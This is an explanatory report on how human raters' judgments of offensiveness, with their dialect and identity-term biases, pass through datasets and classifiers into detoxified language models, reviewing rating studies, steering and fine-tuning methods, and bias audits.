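# Whose judgments of offensiveness are encoded when language models are steered away from toxicity

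## How a toxicity judgment gets from a rater into a model

Language models learn by predicting text, much of it from the web, and they pick up the insults, slurs and threats in it. Methods that make a model produce less of this are called detoxification. They all need some way to tell toxic text from other text. Usually that comes from people who rated online comments, or from a classifier (a program that gives a text a score) that learned from such ratings. Raters disagree, and they too often label as toxic text in some dialects and some text that merely mentions minority groups. A detoxified model therefore reflects particular people's sense of what is offensive.

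The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. This origin probably explains why the definition emphasizes people leaving, since Jigsaw was concerned with people being silenced.

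### From a comment to a label

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) extracted 63 million comments posted on Wikipedia talk pages from 2004 to 2015 and had to choose which ones raters would read. Only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments contained a personal attack, so they added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacking others. Of these, 16.9% contained a personal attack. About two thirds of the comments therefore reached raters because a Wikipedia moderator had blocked the author.

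A rater, called an "annotator" in many papers, is anyone who labels text as toxic or not. Wulczyn and colleagues hired theirs through CrowdFlower, a marketplace for small online tasks, and collected at least ten ratings per comment. They tried several wordings of the question and kept the one that produced the most agreement on 1,000 comments. Each rater also had to score at least 70% on a ten-question test that the researchers had written. Such a test screens out people who click at random, but also careful readers whose idea of an attack differs from the researchers'. This one removed only about 2% of contributors, so the choice of wording may have mattered more. Even so, agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

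Their question was about personal attacks. The toxicity ratings come from a related release, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, in which several CrowdFlower workers marked each of more than 100,000 comments as toxic or healthy.

Aggregation then turns the ten ratings into one label. If seven of ten raters call the comment an attack, majority vote gives it a 1, the same label it would get if all ten had. A soft label records the share, 0.7. Wulczyn and colleagues trained classifiers on both kinds of label, and soft labels gave better results even at predicting the majority's verdict. For their best model, the area under the curve, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless comment, rose from 95.9% to 96.6%. The correlation between the classifier's scores and the share of raters who saw an attack rose much more, from 0.59 to 0.68.

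Jigsaw published the data for its 2018 toxic-comment competition with majority labels. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 159,571 training comments, each with a 0 or 1 for toxicity and for five subtypes such as threat and insult. Later researchers usually mean this collection when they write "Jigsaw data". It omits dissenting ratings and any information about who gave them. This matters most when the dissenters are in-group raters, people who belong to the group a comment is about or who speak the dialect it uses, because a majority of outsiders can outvote them without anyone noticing. Pluralistic labels avoid this by recording who gave each rating, so that different groups' judgments can be recovered later. A later Jigsaw dataset partly does this. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic comments* describes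 individual ratings from almost 9,000 people.

Researchers can also discard the comments that raters disagreed about themselves. Before training any models for *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) dropped every comment that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic.

Labeled data can be biased in two ways. Annotation bias occurs when raters wrongly label some kinds of text as toxic more often than others. The main example is African American English (AAE), a rule-governed dialect spoken by many Black Americans, which raters unfamiliar with it tend to misread. Studies usually compare it with White-aligned English (WAE), meaning text whose features are statistically associated with white speakers. Sampling bias comes from which texts are collected, and it can occur even when raters label them all correctly. Much abuse is aimed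 at minorities, so identity terms, words such as "gay" or "Muslim" that name a social group, appear more often in the toxic examples than in the harmless ones. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* gives this as the reason an early Jigsaw model flagged harmless comments that mentioned race, religion or gender. Better raters would misread AAE less often, but they would not change a sample in which most sentences containing "gay" are insults.

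### The classifier that stands in for the raters

Nobody can pay ten people to read everything a model writes, so a classifier scores the text instead. The best known is Perspective API, a free web service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. It gives a piece of text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for attributes such as profanity and identity attack. Clients decide how to use the scores. Rieder and Skop point out that one website may use them to warn commenters before they post, while another may publish low-scoring comments with no human review.

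Jigsaw built Perspective for comment sections. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have also used it to evaluate their models' output and remove harmful training data, according to Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 academic papers that use or study the tool, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data.

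They also found that Perspective publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude *and* likely to make people leave a discussion, but its instructions let raters apply the label for either reason alone, so the label covers more comments. Jigsaw did not document who rated the data behind the service, so an outsider can show that it over-flags a dialect but cannot establish whether the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments caused it. The open Wikipedia release does include some demographic data on its raters. A score of 0.7 reflects the model's confidence on an artificial mix of half toxic and half harmless comments, not a prediction that 70% of people would object. Each research team picks its own cut-off.

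Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, offers no direct help with migration, and cites lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced. The ratings will still have an influence after the shutdown, because Detoxify, the open alternative that researchers use most, was trained on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions. A team that switches to it keeps much of the same notion of toxicity.

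### Ways of changing the model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state or activation. Each layer of the model updates this list, and the final version determines the probabilities for the next token. The updates depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that change during training but, unlike activations, stay the same from one text to the next.

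Fine-tuning is further training. In its simplest form, developers continue training the model on comments that raters labelled non-toxic, in the hope that it forgets the toxic language it learned earlier. The raters' labels determine which comments the model is trained on, and any comment they wrongly label toxic is left out.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is fine-tuning on pairs. Each pair has a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected, more toxic one y⁻, and training minimizes

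L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability under the original model, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model in training stays to the original. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The judgment comes from the person or system that sorted the answers into preferred and rejected.

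Representation-level detoxification works more directly on the model's hidden states. An early version is PPLM ("plug and play language models"). As Xu and colleagues describe it, the developer first trains a toxicity classifier on the hidden states. As the model generates text, PPLM repeatedly computes which direction of change in each state would lower the classifier's score and shifts the state slightly in that direction.

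A simpler method needs no classifier. Run the toxic comments through the model and average their activations at some layer; do the same with the non-toxic ones; subtract. The result is a steering direction, and this way of computing it is called difference in means. During generation the hidden state changes to

h' = h − αv, with v = μ_toxic − μ_non-toxic.

Here h is the hidden state of one token at the chosen layer, h' is the state that replaces it, the two μ's are the average activations, and α ≥ 0 sets the strength. At α = 1 the state moves by the full distance between the averages. Some papers define v with the opposite sign and add it, which has the same effect.

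Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, proved that this shift changes the toxic representations by the smallest mean squared distance of any affine map (multiply by a matrix, add a vector) that moves their average onto the non-toxic average. Any such map must move the average by μ_non-toxic − μ_toxic, and the mean squared movement cannot be smaller than the square of the average movement. Moving every point by exactly that vector reaches the minimum. But the theorem takes the labels as given, and it covers only the case where toxic texts alone are shifted. In common practice, the shift applies to every token the model processes, toxic or not.

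A more permanent option edits the weights. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, compared a model's activations on 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and extracted candidate directions at each layer. They ranked the candidates by how many of the words most closely tied to each one appear on a list of bad words, and condensed the top-ranking ones into a small set of perpendicular unit vectors v₁ to vᵣ, the toxic subspace. Then they replaced each relevant weight matrix W with

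W_clean = (I − P)W, where P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vᵣvᵣᵀ

and I is the identity matrix. P picks out the part of any vector that lies in the toxic subspace, so after the edit these weights can no longer write anything there. There is no strength to tune at generation time and nothing to switch off.

Duan and colleagues lowered Qwen3-8B's average toxicity score, as graded by Detoxify, from 0.452 to 0.253, compared with 0.392 for DPO and 0.415 for ordinary safety fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues had warned that erasing a concept is different from steering away from it, and that a model that cannot tell toxic from harmless text might even produce more toxic text. When Duan and colleagues skipped the ranking with the bad-word list, toxicity was 0.298 and the text model's quality suffered. So the people who compiled the word list influence the result, as do the people who labelled the sentences.

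These families overlap somewhat, because fine-tuning changes hidden states as a by-product of changing weights. The method in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) belongs to both families, since it fine-tunes on DPO-style pairs with the explicit aim of giving toxic and harmless continuations similar hidden states.

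Other methods use the raters' judgments to change what the user sees, but leave the original model's internal representations of the prompt unchanged. Output filtering has the model write several continuations, ten in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, and returns the one that a classifier scores as least toxic. GeDi, which they also tested, reweights the model's next-word probabilities using those of a second, smaller model trained on the toxicity data.

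### A recipe from 2026

In a current example, *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) took 2,000 comments labelled toxic from the Jigsaw competition data and 2,000 with no toxicity label of any kind. He computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations in the middle layer of each of two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. He tested the steered models on RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of text openings with Perspective scores attached. The models continued 3,000 openings that scored at least 0.5 and 3,000 that scored lower, each for up to 50 tokens. The main grader was toxic-bert, a classifier also trained on Jigsaw data.

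Steering works well by that measure. At strength α = 3, it cut average toxicity on the high-scoring prompts from 0.167 to 0.025 for Gemma and from 0.213 to 0.050 for Granite.

This experiment uses the majority votes of Jigsaw's raters to define the direction, then uses a classifier trained on their votes to conclude that the direction succeeded. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same circularity across the field, where researchers often use one tool to label the data, filter it and grade the outcome. If the raters mistook a dialect for abuse, a model that avoids the dialect gets a better score. Which of the experiment's prompts count as toxic also depends on the version of the classifier. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective, the number of prompts that counted as toxic fell by 49%.

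Makarov added three more judges: a classifier trained on offensive tweets, one trained on a dataset called ToxiGen, and a commercial model with undisclosed training data. The choice of judge affected the findings. A more elaborate version of his method beat plain difference in means on Gemma when scored by toxic-bert and the tweet classifier, but the ToxiGen classifier's scores did not confirm this. Extra judges guard against the quirks of a single dataset, but they offer less protection against a misreading that most raters share.

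A direction can be based on very few human judgments. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) fitted a related kind of steering on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic Jigsaw sentences and cut the toxicity of Gemma-2-2B by a factor of 5.5. With so few examples, a few mislabelled sentences in AAE could be a noticeable share of the data that defines "toxic" for the method.

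A toxicity score cannot reveal that kind of damage, so researchers also need a measure of what the model has lost. The usual one is perplexity, which says how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens it is

exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | the tokens before it) ),

so a perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Papers use it in two ways that are easy to confuse. Makarov had a separate model compute the perplexity of the steered model's output, which tests whether the output is still fluent; at α = 3 the median was about a third higher than without steering. Xu and colleagues instead computed the detoxified model's own perplexity on fixed, harmless tweets in AAE and in WAE. If it rises more for AAE, detoxification has cost the model more of its grasp of that dialect.

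That measure makes it possible to compare methods that start from the same flawed labels. Fine-tuning spreads the raters' judgments over many small changes to the weights, while steering can compress them into a single vector and apply it to every token. It is an open question whether steering therefore amplifies rater bias more than fine-tuning does. Another is whether using different raters, combining their ratings differently, or keeping their disagreement in the labels would reduce the bias.

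## What rating studies show about who finds which text offensive

Some of the disagreement among raters depends on who they are, and some would arise between any two people. To distinguish these kinds of disagreement, researchers show the same texts to many raters and record characteristics of each rater.

### Identity and attitudes

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies run in the United States. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (AAE) and five contained swearwords, with no overlap. One anti-Black post asked where white history month was, and one post with swearwords was about mosquito bites.

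Each participant rated how offensive a post seemed to them, how offensive it could seem to anyone, and how racist it was. The researchers averaged the first two ratings into one offensiveness score. Participants then answered questions about seven attitudes, including support for free speech, traditional values and a belief in "correct" English. The questions on racist beliefs included whether discrimination against minorities is still a problem in the United States.

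The second study looked more like ordinary dataset collection. Its 173 participants rated 571 posts, and each post got two ratings from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black raters.

In the first study, people who scored higher on racist beliefs tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). More conservative people did too, though the correlations were weaker (−0.37 and −0.44). The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so racist beliefs account for about a quarter of the variation in how offensive people found the posts. Race accounts for only about 1%. Black raters gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters 3.59, a small gap compared with the spread within each group.

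The figure of a quarter is probably somewhat inflated, because the questionnaire and the posts express some of the same views. One questionnaire statement is that minorities have gained more economically than they deserve. In one of the posts, the writer complains about not getting government benefits "just for being white". Anyone who agrees with the statement is unlikely to object to the post.

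For AAE posts the pattern was reversed, but much weaker. In the first study, raters with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to rate the AAE posts as racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Conservative politics had a correlation of 0.08 with the same ratings, just short of statistical significance. None of the measured rater traits was significantly related to how *offensive* raters found the AAE posts.

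In the second study, conservative raters scored posts in African American English (AAE) higher for offensiveness (a coefficient of 0.14) and for racism (0.21), and raters with traditional values also found them more offensive (0.14). Raters' racist beliefs had a similar effect on offensiveness scores (0.13), but it narrowly missed significance. Some of these differences may reflect a reaction to vulgarity rather than to the dialect, because the posts could also contain swearwords and slurs, and conservatives in the first study had found plain swearing more offensive too. The largest effect was for AAE posts containing a reclaimed form of the N-word, which conservative raters scored as considerably more racist (0.47).

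More conservative raters, and those with more racist beliefs, flagged African American English (AAE) more and anti-Black language less. The evidence for the finding about anti-Black language is far stronger than for the one about AAE.

Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, though Sap and colleagues had expected them to. The first study had only about 80 Black participants, so it could have missed a small difference. It also recorded participants' race but not whether they spoke AAE, which many Black Americans do not. Hiring more Black raters may therefore do little to reduce over-flagging. The researchers recommend recruiting people who speak the dialect, or priming raters to know that its features are not in themselves toxic.

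They also compared Perspective API's scores for the 571 posts with the ratings of different groups of people. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low (p = 0.056). On AAE posts, the correlation was 0.14 higher with the racism ratings of people who value "correct" English than with those of people who do not. It was also 0.08 higher with white raters' judgments than with Black raters', a slight difference that was not quite significant. The researchers call this a pilot study, and the correlations on anti-Black posts are low for both groups.

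### Datasets that keep the disagreement

Most toxicity datasets cannot support this kind of analysis. The open Wikipedia ratings record the gender and education of some raters but not their race, so nobody can check whether Black raters rated African American English (AAE) differently. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) counts 2,893 raters with recorded gender and education, of whom 66% were men and 68% had been to college.

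Three newer datasets keep every rating and describe the person who gave it. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) presents ratings from people around the world of comments used in two of Jigsaw's competitions. Pei and Jurgens (2023) introduced POPQUORN in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*. It covers four tasks, with 1,484 raters who match the US population by sex, age and race. Its offensiveness task collects new ratings of comments from an existing collection called Ruddit (*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, 2024).

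| Dataset | Texts | Raters | Ratings per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, US set | 350 chatbot conversations | 123 in the US | 123 (104 after quality checks) |
| DICES, two-country set | 990 chatbot conversations | 173 in the US and India | 60 to 70 |
| D3CODE | 4,554 online comments | 4,309 in 21 countries | at least 24 |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness part | 1,500 Reddit comments | 262 in the US | about 9 |

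A rater pool that mirrors the population yields few minority ratings per comment. In POPQUORN, 65 of the 262 offensiveness raters belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, so a typical comment has about two ratings from all minorities combined. For the US set of DICES, Aroyo and colleagues instead aimed for equal numbers of raters in each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups, and had every rater rate every item.

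DICES raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a single "yes" was enough to label the reply unsafe. Some questions covered misinformation and product endorsements, so the labels measure more than toxicity. In-house safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%.

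Aroyo and colleagues' quality checks removed 19 people, some for working suspiciously fast and some for giving every conversation the same label. The second rule could exclude someone who sincerely thought every reply was acceptable, and Wulczyn and colleagues' entry test carried the same risk. Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

In the D3CODE dataset, 40% of the comments mention a gender, sexual orientation or religion. Another half are comments that had divided Jigsaw's original raters. Davani and colleagues took a majority vote within each of eight world regions and measured how much these votes varied between regions. They varied most on comments that mention a social group, so the choice of raters matters most for those comments. The standard deviation was 0.47 for them, 0.41 for the previously divisive comments and 0.31 for comments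 chosen for their moral language.

One example is a comment that blames feminism for transgender athletes. Majorities in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found it offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian and Chinese cultural regions did not. But each region's majority on a single comment comes from only about four people, so a different four might have reversed it. Averages over thousands of comments are more reliable.

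In the same study, people within a region also disagreed widely. On a reliability measure where 1 is perfect agreement, raters in Sub-Saharan Africa scored 0.14 among themselves and 0.10 with everyone else, while North American raters scored 0.14 and 0.11. Low scores are expected because the comments were chosen partly for the disagreement they cause, but raters agreed only slightly more within their region than outside it. Davani and colleagues also grouped raters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. One of the six groups was more cohesive than any region, scoring 0.18 among its members and 0.12 with everyone else. The other five were no more cohesive than chance would predict, and one of them was less cohesive than that.

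### When the text is about the rater's own group

Unlike these datasets, *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) systematically assigned texts to the people they are about. Its 828 raters, all in the United States, judged 2,520 posts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities. The posts concern Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, and women. Three members of the targeted group and three people outside it rated each post. They judged how toxic it would be to that group on a scale from 1 to 5, and anything above 3 counted as toxic.

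In-group and out-group labels differed on 27.5% of posts across the whole dataset. Suvarna and colleagues call it "missed harm" when only the in-group raters see a post as toxic, and "amplified harm" when only the out-group raters do. Amplified harm was more common overall, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, but also for those about Black people. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people.

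With three raters in each group, much of that 27.5% could be due to chance. Suppose that 80% of insiders and 80% of outsiders would call a post toxic. A majority of three raters from either group would then call it toxic 90% of the time, and the two majorities would still differ in 19% of cases. Comparing two sets of in-group raters would show how much of the disagreement to attribute to chance. Chance is a poorer explanation for the excess of amplified harm, because it should shift labels in both directions about equally.

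This excess seems to conflict with Sap and colleagues' finding that Black raters were slightly more offended by anti-Black posts than white raters were. The results may differ because Sap and colleagues asked partly about people's own reactions, whereas Suvarna and colleagues asked everyone to judge on behalf of the group. Outsiders who try to be considerate could easily overestimate how much a remark bothers the people it is about.

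Toxicity datasets often present each comment without the conversation around it. To test whether this matters, Suvarna and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a preceding and a following comment for each post, in a harmful and a benign version. After they removed poor ones, 4,302 posts with context remained. Context reduced disagreement between insiders and outsiders for posts about Asian and Black people and increased it for the other six groups, mainly because outsiders missed more harm. When context changed a label, the new label tended to be toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and harmless for posts about the other groups. Raters always judged the post without context first, which may have anchored their second answer, and the conversations were invented. Still, the result suggests that some of the apparent difference between groups comes from people filling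 in the missing context differently.

The researchers then treated the in-group labels as correct and tested classifiers against them. Perspective API matched those labels on 58.6% of test posts. About 40% of the posts in the dataset are toxic, so labeling every post harmless would score about as well. OpenAI's moderation tool reached 63.6%, and the best general-purpose model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, reached 69.7%. Fine-tuning on the new labels raised Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, from 64.3% to 75.2%.

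Most of this improvement did not depend on whose labels the model learned from. The same model reached 72.3% when trained on out-group labels and 74.9% when trained on a majority vote of both groups. Training on in-group labels beat the majority vote by two of the 669 test posts and out-group labels by about 19. The test also used in-group labels, which gave in-group training an advantage.

### How much a rater's group explains

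Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, analysed DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN together. They split each rating into three parts:

y = c(x) + δ(x, z) + ε.

Here y is 1 if a rater calls text x offensive and 0 if not. The baseline c(x) is the share of a broad pool of people who would call it offensive. The group shift δ(x, z) is the difference between that baseline and the share among people with demographic profile z. The residual ε is the rest of the individual judgment, and it averages to zero. If 40% of the pool and 50% of those over 50 find a joke offensive, the baseline is 0.4 and the shift for the older group is 0.1. For a particular 55-year-old who finds it offensive, the residual is 0.5.

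Differences between demographic groups are small compared with the variation they leave unexplained. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation among ratings of the same text in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

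Measures of agreement make differences between groups look smaller than they are. Suppose a fraction p of one group and a fraction q of another call a text offensive. Two members of the first group agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², two members of the second with probability q² + (1 − q)², and one member of each group with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The average of the first two probabilities minus the third is exactly (p − q)². A 3.1-point gap in agreement therefore corresponds to a difference of about 18 points between the groups, for example 41% against 59%, and a majority vote would then label the text harmless in the first group and toxic in the second. Wang and colleagues report 3.1 points as the largest gap, so most differences are smaller than in this example.

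Knowing the group still says little about one person. If 20% of one group and 38% of another find a text offensive, the best guess for anyone in either group is that they do not. Averages are different, because individual quirks cancel out. When a model predicts the average rating of n people, Wang and colleagues show that its expected squared error is

E[(prediction − p̄)²] + σ²/n,

where p̄ is the average rating to be expected from people with those profiles and σ² is the variance of the residuals, which they assume to be independent. A better model can reduce only the first term. For a single rater of an evenly divided text, the second term is close to 0.25, which swamps the 0.03 or so that an 18-point shift contributes. With 100 raters it falls to 0.0025, and the shift becomes easy to see.

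Toxicity labels are averages or majority votes, so the make-up of a rater pool can change them even if nobody could guess a particular rater's answer from their age or race.

Wang and colleagues tested this on nine language models that received only instructions and on four small ones they trained for the task. Each model predicted ratings from the post alone, from the post and the rater's profile, or from both after reasoning about how such a person might read the post. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the success rates on offensive and inoffensive ratings, so guessing scores 0.5. Lower squared error is better.

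| Prediction | Post only | With profile | With profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, balanced accuracy (instructed) | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
| One rater, balanced accuracy (trained) | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.565 |
| Group average, squared error (instructed) | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Group average, squared error (trained) | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Average of all raters, squared error (instructed) | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
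| Average of all raters, squared error (trained) | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

Profiles did not help predict individual ratings but did help predict averages, as the formula suggests. Some of that gain may arise simply because profiles make the model's answers vary. A model that sees only the post will tend to give the same yes or no for every rater, so its average is 0 or 1 even when people are divided. Any variation in its answers moves that average towards the middle.

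But the models also estimated directly what share of a broad pool of raters would object, and rater profiles improved this estimate too. In the instructed models, the squared error fell from 0.065 to about 0.050. Without profiles, models put the share below 10% for 37% of texts, though it was actually that low for only 17%. Describing a particular rater apparently leads a model to predict less consensus.

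The models were much worse at estimating the group shift. When Wang and colleagues replaced a model's shifts with those from randomly chosen texts, its predictions sometimes improved. Some of the models' reasoning relied on stereotypes, such as the idea that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offence.

Results from BERT, an older and much smaller language model, show the effect of aggregating ratings more clearly. When trained on majority votes, BERT had a squared error of 0.059 in estimating the share of people who would object. Training it on the individual ratings instead halved the error to 0.029, lower than that of any of the larger models. Adding the raters' demographics made almost no difference, with errors of 0.028 to 0.030.

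These results are compatible with the strong effects that Sap and colleagues found for anti-Black posts. The profiles that Wang and colleagues used contain region, country, age, gender, race, education and socio-economic status, depending on the dataset, but not political views or attitudes. Sap and colleagues found that race explained little and beliefs much more. The 6.2% is also an average over many kinds of text, so it would hide the disagreement of a group that judges most comments like everyone else but differs sharply on the few that concern it or use its dialect.

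### Error, unclear instructions and differing values

A rater may disagree with the majority because they misunderstood the task, read vague instructions differently or have different values. A majority vote treats these cases alike, but Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that each needs a different response. Better training of raters helps with mistakes and clearer wording helps with vagueness, but when values differ, someone has to decide whose should count.

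Asking raters to explain every label is expensive, and people are often wrong about their own reasons. Oesterling and colleagues instead inferred the rules that each DICES rater seemed to follow. A language model first marked which concepts from a long list appeared in each conversation, such as a false factual claim or a chatbot that changes the subject. An algorithm then searched for a short set of rules of the form "unsafe if A and B are present, or if C and D are" that reproduced a single rater's labels. The researchers compared these rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels.

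The method was first tested on language models acting as raters. GPT-4o was told to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the inferred rules reflected this difference. On two other safety datasets, such rules matched between 71% and 83% of the labels that five models gave to new texts.

The method revealed that some human raters had made plain mistakes. They were asked to judge the chatbot's reply but marked conversations as unsafe because the user had been offensive. In other cases the instructions were unclear. When a user said something objectionable and the chatbot changed the subject, the experts considered the reply safe, but some raters thought the chatbot should have objected. Others disliked friendly follow-up questions that invited the user to continue.

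The evidence on values is thinner. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot later replied kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it. DICES has only 36 Millennials and 31 older raters, so a difference on one conversation could be chance. It could also reflect unclear instructions about whether a chatbot must correct falsehoods. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and differences in values are hard to tell apart, and that their method shows what people disagree about but not why. They also say they used all 123 raters, apparently including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded, which may make mistakes look more common than they are.

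A rater may label a comment in African American English (AAE) offensive because they mistake a friendly expression for an insult, or because they understand it but think it too coarse for a public discussion. Information about the dialect might correct the first rater's mistake, but both raters give the same label. Researchers also cannot rely on raters to report confusion. Raters in D3CODE could choose "I do not understand this message" for English comments, and those in North America did so 6% of the time, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese cultural region. It seems unlikely that raters in the latter two regions understood the comments better.

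Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that a system flags whatever any group considers harmful. This would catch harm that the majority misses. But the added rules can only make a text less acceptable, so they could not help speakers of a dialect whose harmless posts the majority already flags, and would probably make their situation worse.

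All of this evidence concerns people's reactions to text, or classifiers that imitate those reactions. A language model trained on the same ratings could reproduce their biases, weaken them or exaggerate them, and surveys cannot show which. To find out, researchers have to train models on different people's judgments and compare the models' outputs, as one team did with ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany.

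## What audits show about dialect and identity terms in datasets and classifiers

Researchers audit labelled datasets, and the classifiers trained on them, by checking whether harmless text gets flagged more often when it mentions a certain group or uses a certain dialect. Two early audits, one of identity terms and one of African American English (AAE), found similar false alarms with different causes.

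### Identity terms

Jigsaw's first toxicity classifiers gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. "Queer" and "homosexual" were similarly overrepresented in the toxic comments, while "feminist" and "atheist" were not.

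Bayes' rule turns these figures into the share of comments with the word "gay" that were toxic:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay").

In the researchers' test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had about the same share, about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 12% of those containing "white". The figure for "gay" is 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, where 0.03 is the share of toxic comments that contain the word and 0.005 is the share of all comments that do. On this data, a classifier that treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity is right more often than wrong even if the raters labelled every comment correctly, so the problem is mainly sampling bias.

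Dixon and colleagues therefore left the labels unchanged and added harmless text. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, enough to lower the toxic share of examples containing each over-represented term to that of the whole dataset. They balanced short and long comments separately because toxic comments tend to be short. They did not need raters to label the added passages, since encyclopedia articles are rarely abusive, and a check of 1,000 passages found 99.5% of them non-toxic.

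The new classifier was tested on the same templates filled with dozens of identity terms, including the harmless "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and the toxic "I hate all [term]". The gap between each term's false alarm rate and the overall rate, summed across terms, fell 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9. Adding 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead raised the sum slightly, to 77.7, so the improvement did not come simply from having more text. The new classifier remained about as good at telling toxic comments from harmless ones in general.

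Still, over two thirds of the unevenness remained. A classifier may not learn much from encyclopedia prose about how people use these words in conversation. Biased ratings could also have contributed, since nobody re-rated the original comments.

### African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets often used in hate-speech research. Raters had sorted about 25,000 tweets in one collection into hate speech, offensive language or neither, and about 100,000 in the other into hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Neither collection included dialect labels, so the researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model built from census data on race and 60 million tweets with known locations.

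The more a tweet's wording resembled African American English (AAE), the more likely raters were to call it offensive in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive in the other (0.35). The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The first flagged as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that raters had not called offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in White-aligned English (WAE). The second flagged as abusive 26.0% of the AAE tweets that raters had not called abusive, compared with 4.5% of such WAE tweets. It also failed to flag 30.5% of the WAE tweets that raters had labelled hateful, abusive or spam, but only 4.2% of the AAE ones.

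These error rates are measured against the raters' own labels, so the raters' bias alone can't explain them. The first classifier flagged almost half of the AAE tweets that raters had found inoffensive. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) likewise attribute the bias to both the ratings and the tendency of models to amplify patterns in them.

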